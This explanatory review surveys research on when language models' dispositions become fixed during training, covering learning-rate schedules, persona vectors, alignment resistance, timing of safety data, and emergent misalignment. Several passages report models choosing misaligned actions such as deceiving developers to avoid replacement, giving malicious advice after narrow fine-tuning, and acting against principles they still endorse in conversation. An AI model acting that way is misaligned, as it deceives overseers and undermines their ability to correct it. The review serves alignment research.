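Several of these experiments kept the learning rate constant to isolate the effects of learning itself. Engineers normally lower the rate towards the end of training because smaller steps let a network settle on a more accurate solution. When Plantinga and colleagues added one training pass with a falling rate, the share of German words their network got wrong fell from 6.17 to 5.34 per cent.

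Engineers impose a form of closure when they lower the learning rate during training. The rate falls on a schedule regardless of what the network has learned, so this closure fits the maturational account better than entrenchment. Unlike the brain's brakes on plasticity, the learning rate is a single number that an engineer can raise again at any time.

Raising the learning rate again may not undo all the effects of lowering it. *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that lowering the rate improves a model's scores at the end of pretraining but makes the model less adaptable afterwards, possibly because a falling rate leads the weights to a "sharp" solution, where small changes quickly increase the error. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* describes a direct test in which researchers continued pretraining a three-billion-parameter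 model with and without a falling rate. The result was inconclusive because the run lasted only 2,000 steps and used different text from the original training.

Another setting, *weight decay*, continually shrinks a network's weights towards zero. Achille and colleagues found that more weight decay made the critical period for blur longer and less sharply defined. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) tested nine models with one billion parameters, combining three levels of weight decay with three learning rates, and fine-tuned them all on six sets of reasoning problems. At every learning rate, more weight decay in pretraining gave better results after fine-tuning. The model with the best pretraining score was not always the best after fine-tuning, so engineers who choose settings by that score alone may lose plasticity without noticing.

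## When do the dispositions of a language model become fixed?

Research on loss of plasticity measures how well a network can still learn new material. Developers of AI assistants also need to know whether later training can still change a model's *dispositions*, its stable tendencies to act or choose in a certain way across situations. They want a model trained to be honest to stay honest, but they also want to be able to remove a tendency to deceive if they discover one. Several experiments published in 2026 tested when dispositions become fixed during training, and their results differed.

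### From raw text to an assistant

Developers train a language model in stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical sequence for models with 6.9 billion parameters. In pretraining, the models learned to predict the next token in 500 billion tokens of web text. Midtraining continued the same task on 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents. Post-training then turned the models into assistants. They first learned to imitate the answers in 2.15 million sample conversations, which contained about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent as many as the earlier stages. They then learned to favour the better answer in each of 270,000 pairs, a step called preference optimisation. Many developers also add reinforcement learning.

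A model that predicts novels, speeches and forum arguments has to learn how a wide range of people and characters talk and act. In *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue that post-training selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", rather than creating it. As evidence, they note that the internal patterns behind an assistant's sycophancy or sarcasm also respond to people who show those traits in pretraining text. Assistants also give some answers that post-training is unlikely to have rewarded. An assistant may describe itself as having human ancestors, and when the researchers prompted one to reveal a secret goal, it named making paperclips, a stock goal in stories about dangerous AI.

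Marks and colleagues caution that some internal patterns appear only in post-training, and that researchers may find patterns inherited from pretraining more easily. They are also unsure how much an assistant's character explains its behaviour. If their account is right, pretraining limits which characters are available, but the choice among them can stay open until late in training.

### What "fixed" could mean

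A disposition might count as fixed because it appears early, because later training barely changes it, or because it returns after training has removed it. It can have one of these properties without the others.

To find out how early traits appear, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, studied saved copies of a seven-billion-parameter model called OLMo-3. Developers save such copies, known as *checkpoints*, throughout training. The researchers had each checkpoint write about a character with a certain trait, such as evil, and about one with the opposite trait. They recorded the activity of the network's units in each case and calculated a "persona vector":

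v = average activity with the trait − average activity with its opposite

Adding a multiple of v to the network's activity while it writes strengthens the trait in the text. Vectors that did this existed after only 0.22 per cent of pretraining and still worked on the finished assistant. They may have existed earlier, but the first checkpoints could not write coherently enough for the researchers to test them.

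The vector for evil reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens, while the one for humour barely worked by the end of pretraining. Training also kept refining the vectors. The earliest had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the final versions, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions.

These vectors show that a model can portray an evil character, as any model that predicts fiction well must be able to do, but not that it tends to behave like one. Preference optimisation later weakened the effect of the vectors for evil and sycophancy, so neither trait was resistant to change just because it was present early.

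The best-known evidence that dispositions can return comes from Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They took post-trained models and trained them further on a small amount of opposing data. The post-trained behaviour faded quickly at first, then more slowly as the models approached their pretraining behaviour. Models reverted faster when their post-training had been more thorough. Larger models and models with more pretraining data reverted more strongly.

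Ji and colleagues explain this by the amounts of data. In their mathematical model, a little further training makes a network fit all its earlier data less well, and the damage to each dataset follows approximately this rule:

n₁ × Δ₁ = n₂ × Δ₂

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the pretraining and post-training datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the amounts by which the model's fit to each worsens. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times as large as the post-training dataset, the model's fit to the post-training data worsens 1,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the datasets as combined, so the result depends on their sizes and not on their order. On this account, pretraining behaviour returns because there is so much pretraining data, and the same data would affect the model as strongly if it had come last. For this to be a critical period, the timing of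 the data would also have to matter.

### Safety data from the start, or later?

Three research groups varied the timing directly. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web text that another model had rewritten to explain the dangers, and examples of an assistant refusing harmful requests. In some runs, a special tag also marked harmful passages. The models began to receive this material at the start, after 20 per cent of the tokens or after 60 per cent, and until then received only text that was already safe.

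The best starting point depended on the test. When the models generated text normally, those that started after 20 or 60 per cent were often the safest, both before and after post-training. A model that received only safe text was the least safe before post-training, perhaps because it had never learned what harmful text looks like. Even harmless extra training can weaken safety, so the researchers then trained the models on school mathematics. After that, starting at about 20 per cent worked best. But when they used the tag to discard risky continuations as the model wrote, starting from the beginning worked best. Starting early also made it easier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the network's internal activity.

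These models differed in the amount of safety data as well as its timing. Safety data were part of the mixture for 600 billion tokens when introduced earliest and for only 240 billion when introduced latest. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but note that more safety data did not consistently make a model safer. The amount alone therefore cannot explain the results, but it could have hidden part of the effect of timing, for example if more data helped while an early start did harm.

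### Stories about well-behaved machines

Tice and colleagues studied how text about AI affects a model's own choices. They had the language model Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on texts about AI safety. In each question, an AI assistant must choose between an acceptable action and a "misaligned" one, such as deceiving its developers to avoid replacement. Other models then generated millions of news articles, stories, textbook chapters and other documents about AI systems in similar situations. These documents made up about 1 per cent of the training text. The table shows how often models chose the misaligned action before post-training.

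| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Most text about AI removed | 31 per cent | 22 per cent |
| Extra documents about misaligned AI | 51 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9 per cent | 6 per cent |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones and worked better than removing text about AI. The effect extended to questions for which the researchers had generated no documents, so the models had not just memorised answers.

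The researchers also tried adding documents only during midtraining (the last 9 per cent of training before post-training) or only within the last 1 per cent. These late additions changed the models' choices more than documents spread over the whole of training. After identical post-training, however, the late additions had slightly less effect. Models that had received good examples throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 15.2 per cent for those that had received them at the very end, with about a tenth as many added documents.

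A model that received bad examples throughout was more misaligned before post-training than one trained on ordinary web text, but less misaligned afterwards. Some models that received bad examples late were still more misaligned after post-training. Early exposure may help a model to represent bad behaviour clearly, which could make that behaviour easier to suppress in post-training, but Tice and colleagues did not test this explanation.

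### Values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, matched the amount of exposure more closely. They had a model write first-person reflections, averaging 53 tokens, for about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining collection. Each reflection judged its document by a written set of principles, called a constitution. One network received the reflections from the start of pretraining, while another received the same reflections only in the final stage. Both learned from the same tokens in total and had the same post-training.

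The early network did better on questions about the constitution. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among 16 values, whereas the late network and networks without reflections ranked learning and creativity highest. In dilemmas the training had not targeted, the early network chose risky actions about 19 percentage points less often. Late reflections hardly affected these choices, but they worked at least as well as early ones in making the network refuse harmful requests.

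The 19-point difference came from networks with 3 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, and it was only about 4 points in networks with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The early network's advantage on the harder constitution questions was also larger at the bigger size, at 14 points compared with about 7. Experiments on small models could therefore miss an advantage of early training. But the study compared only two sizes, which differed in both parameters and training text, so it does not show which of these matters. The researchers measured the probabilities the networks gave to prepared answers, because networks of this size often avoided a choice when they wrote freely.

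The early network's values affected its answers to the dilemmas only if the post-training conversations had the same reflective style as the earlier comments. Minder and colleagues call this link "persona binding". Early learning can thus stay hidden until a later stage reveals it, somewhat as a chick's imprinting later affects its choice of mate. In another test, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution. The early network still cited such articles 21 per cent as often as after full post-training, while a network without reflections never cited them.

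In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) also inserted comments throughout pretraining, but theirs were short labels indicating whether the preceding passage was safe. Networks trained with these labels complied with fewer harmful requests than networks that received safety training only in post-training. The researchers did not try adding the labels late, and they also changed the post-training, so their results do not show that an early start matters.

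### Why the results differ

The researchers disagree partly because they measured different things. Refusing a harmful request is a fairly uniform response that a network can learn from recent examples, while choosing well in a dilemma requires it to apply a principle to a new case. Minder and colleagues found that interventions which largely destroyed refusals left the early network's lead in value choices intact. Late training may therefore be enough for refusals but not for broader values.

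Tice and colleagues' documents also resembled their test much more closely. For each of 2,671 questions, they generated about 2,800 documents describing an AI that made the acceptable choice in a similar situation. The reflections concerned ordinary web pages and never mentioned the test dilemmas. Recent exposure could easily matter more when the test resembles the training text.

The learning rate may matter too. Tice and colleagues raised it again at the start of midtraining, so their late documents could change the weights considerably. Minder and colleagues added their late reflections during the "cooldown" at the end of pretraining, when developers normally lower the rate. Part of the apparent advantage of teaching values early could therefore come from larger weight updates. Neither group tested this by adding the same late material at different learning rates.

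Model size alone cannot explain the disagreement. Early reflections helped more in the larger of Minder and colleagues' two networks than in the smaller one. But late documents worked very well in Tice and colleagues' models, which were more than twice the size of that larger network.

Even the closest comparison does not separate the effect of starting early from the effect of spreading out the exposure. The early network received its reflections across all of pretraining, in many different contexts, while the late network received them in a short block. The spacing alone might have produced the benefit. The researchers could test this by spreading the reflections over only the second half of pretraining, when the learning rate is still high enough for large changes.

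Research on specialised knowledge suggests that spacing does matter. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek and colleagues (2026) trained one-billion-parameter models on chemistry, written music or mathematical proofs. Developers usually save such text for fine-tuning. Baek and colleagues also mixed it into pretraining, as 1 to 5 per cent of the tokens, and then fine-tuned the models on it as usual. These models predicted new specialised text better than models trained on such text only during fine-tuning, and they retained more of their general knowledge.

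The final errors fell by only 0.8 to 2 per cent, but the practical gain could be larger. On the music data, the mixed model matched the other model's best result with 1.75 times less pretraining text. The models in the comparison could repeat the specialised text during fine-tuning for as long as it helped, so more repetition at that stage would not have closed the gap. General text surrounding the specialised examples seems to keep a model from memorising them.

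With only 30 million tokens of music, adding the data in the last tenth of pretraining worked better than starting earlier, because a longer period repeated the same text too many times. The result is therefore not evidence that the model was more receptive late in training. The study measured knowledge and skill, which may not follow the same timing as honesty or a preference for fairness.

### When a little later training changes a lot

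A small amount of later training can overturn a language model's early dispositions, which suggests that they are not fixed in a strong sense. Fine-tuning on a narrow task can change how a model behaves in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of bad advice in one field, such as health or car maintenance. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For instance, after training on bad car advice, it suggested a bank robbery when asked for quick ways to make money.

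The researchers traced much of this change to a pattern of internal activity that they called a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern in the original model made its answers malicious, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the problem. Further training on 200 harmless examples completely removed the misalignment from a model fine-tuned on insecure code, so small datasets could reverse the broad change in behaviour as well as cause it.

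Later work connects such patterns to pretraining. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar patterns in four open-weight models. They then searched a million web documents for text linked to these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) likewise argues that narrow fine-tuning draws on characters the model can already portray.

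This helps explain how a trait can appear early and yet be easy to switch on or off. A model has already learned what villains are like from thousands of stories in its pretraining text, so fine-tuning only has to make a villain a more likely source of the assistant's answers. A disposition without familiar examples in that text might be much harder to produce so quickly.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, September 2026) is the clearest test of whether the effects of midtraining resist later change. The researchers trained models of up to 110 billion parameters to choose ships for fictional trading routes. During midtraining, they trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice.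 When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the practice examples, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured profit over the charter. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time. This is less surprising than the 2 per cent figure suggests, because the other examples fitted both motives, so all the examples that could distinguish the two favoured profit. Even so, 164 direct demonstrations outweighed millions of tokens about the charter.

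The altered model still explained and endorsed the charter in ordinary conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change. Reinforcement learning also weakened midtraining's influence on choices, although the models still sometimes quoted the charter in their written reasoning before choosing profit.

Midtraining did help with rules that the later examples left out. The charter had seven rules, and in one experiment fine-tuning demonstrated only five of them. Every model learned those five, whether or not it had been midtrained on the charter. For the other two, midtraining on the charter raised the rate of correct choices from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model, but only from 26 to 37 per cent in one with 27 billion parameters. The benefit was smaller when the midtraining documents described these two rules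 in general terms instead of demonstrating them.

These results conflict with Minder and colleagues' conclusion that post-training "cannot install values that were not learned in pretraining", because fine-tuning alone taught the demonstrated rules well. But obeying five rules in an invented shipping game is much narrower than having values that guide unfamiliar choices, and the models applied the two rules missing from the demonstrations unreliably. Earlier training may matter most in situations that later examples do not cover.

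Midtraining can also limit the spread of bad habits. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a special midtraining stage before fine-tuning models on risky advice. The stage reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 49 to 21 per cent on questions similar to the fine-tuning data, and from 41 to 17 per cent on other questions. Rewording the fine-tuning prompts to ask for the bad advice was simpler, and worked better on similar questions and about as well on others. When a prompt asks for bad advice, giving it is weaker evidence of a bad character. Tice and colleagues' documents about well-behaved AI did not prevent emergent misalignment, so protection against one kind of bad behaviour need not extend to another.

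### How far does the comparison with brains go?

Minder and colleagues review other groups' work on early exposure and remark that such timing effects might resemble critical periods in vision. Their own early network kept its lead in value choices after further training on 60,000 chemistry examples, although its values weakened. Refusals were much less durable, and compliance with directly harmful requests rose in every network from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent.

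However, when the researchers repeated the chemistry training with 3,000 of the old safety examples mixed in, equal to 5 per cent of the new data, compliance stayed at about 2 per cent and the networks kept most of their values. Developers call this method *replay*. An experimenter who restores light to a kitten has no way to replay its first months of vision. But in Baek and colleagues' experiments, replaying general text during fine-tuning did not make up for a lack of specialised text in pretraining.

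Developers can also return to a saved checkpoint. Tice and colleagues used one to create models that shared the same training up to midtraining but were trained differently afterwards. Biologists cannot make such exact copies of a young animal. A developer can also use a checkpoint to discard a harmful stage of training and try another, though the model loses everything useful it learned after that point. Even if no fine-tuning could remove an early disposition, the developer could therefore still replace it by retraining from an earlier checkpoint, though this would be expensive.

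A language model has no biological clock. Its weights stay the same unless someone trains it, whereas a kitten's visual cortex eventually loses plasticity even in darkness. People decide when pretraining ends, what text the model trains on next and how fast the learning rate falls. They can also change the order of the training data. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, moves safety examples from post-training into midtraining, where the model learns them together with general reasoning.

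The blur experiments showed that early learning can have lasting effects even without a clock. To test for a comparable effect on values, researchers could give the same reflections to different copies of a model in the first, middle or last tenth of pretraining. They would keep the learning rate constant and train every copy for equally long on ordinary text after its reflections ended. If the copy that received the reflections earliest still made better choices than the others, early exposure would be the likely cause. The researchers could then give the other copies more reflections at a high learning rate. If those copies caught up, the early part of pretraining would be a sensitive period rather than a critical one.
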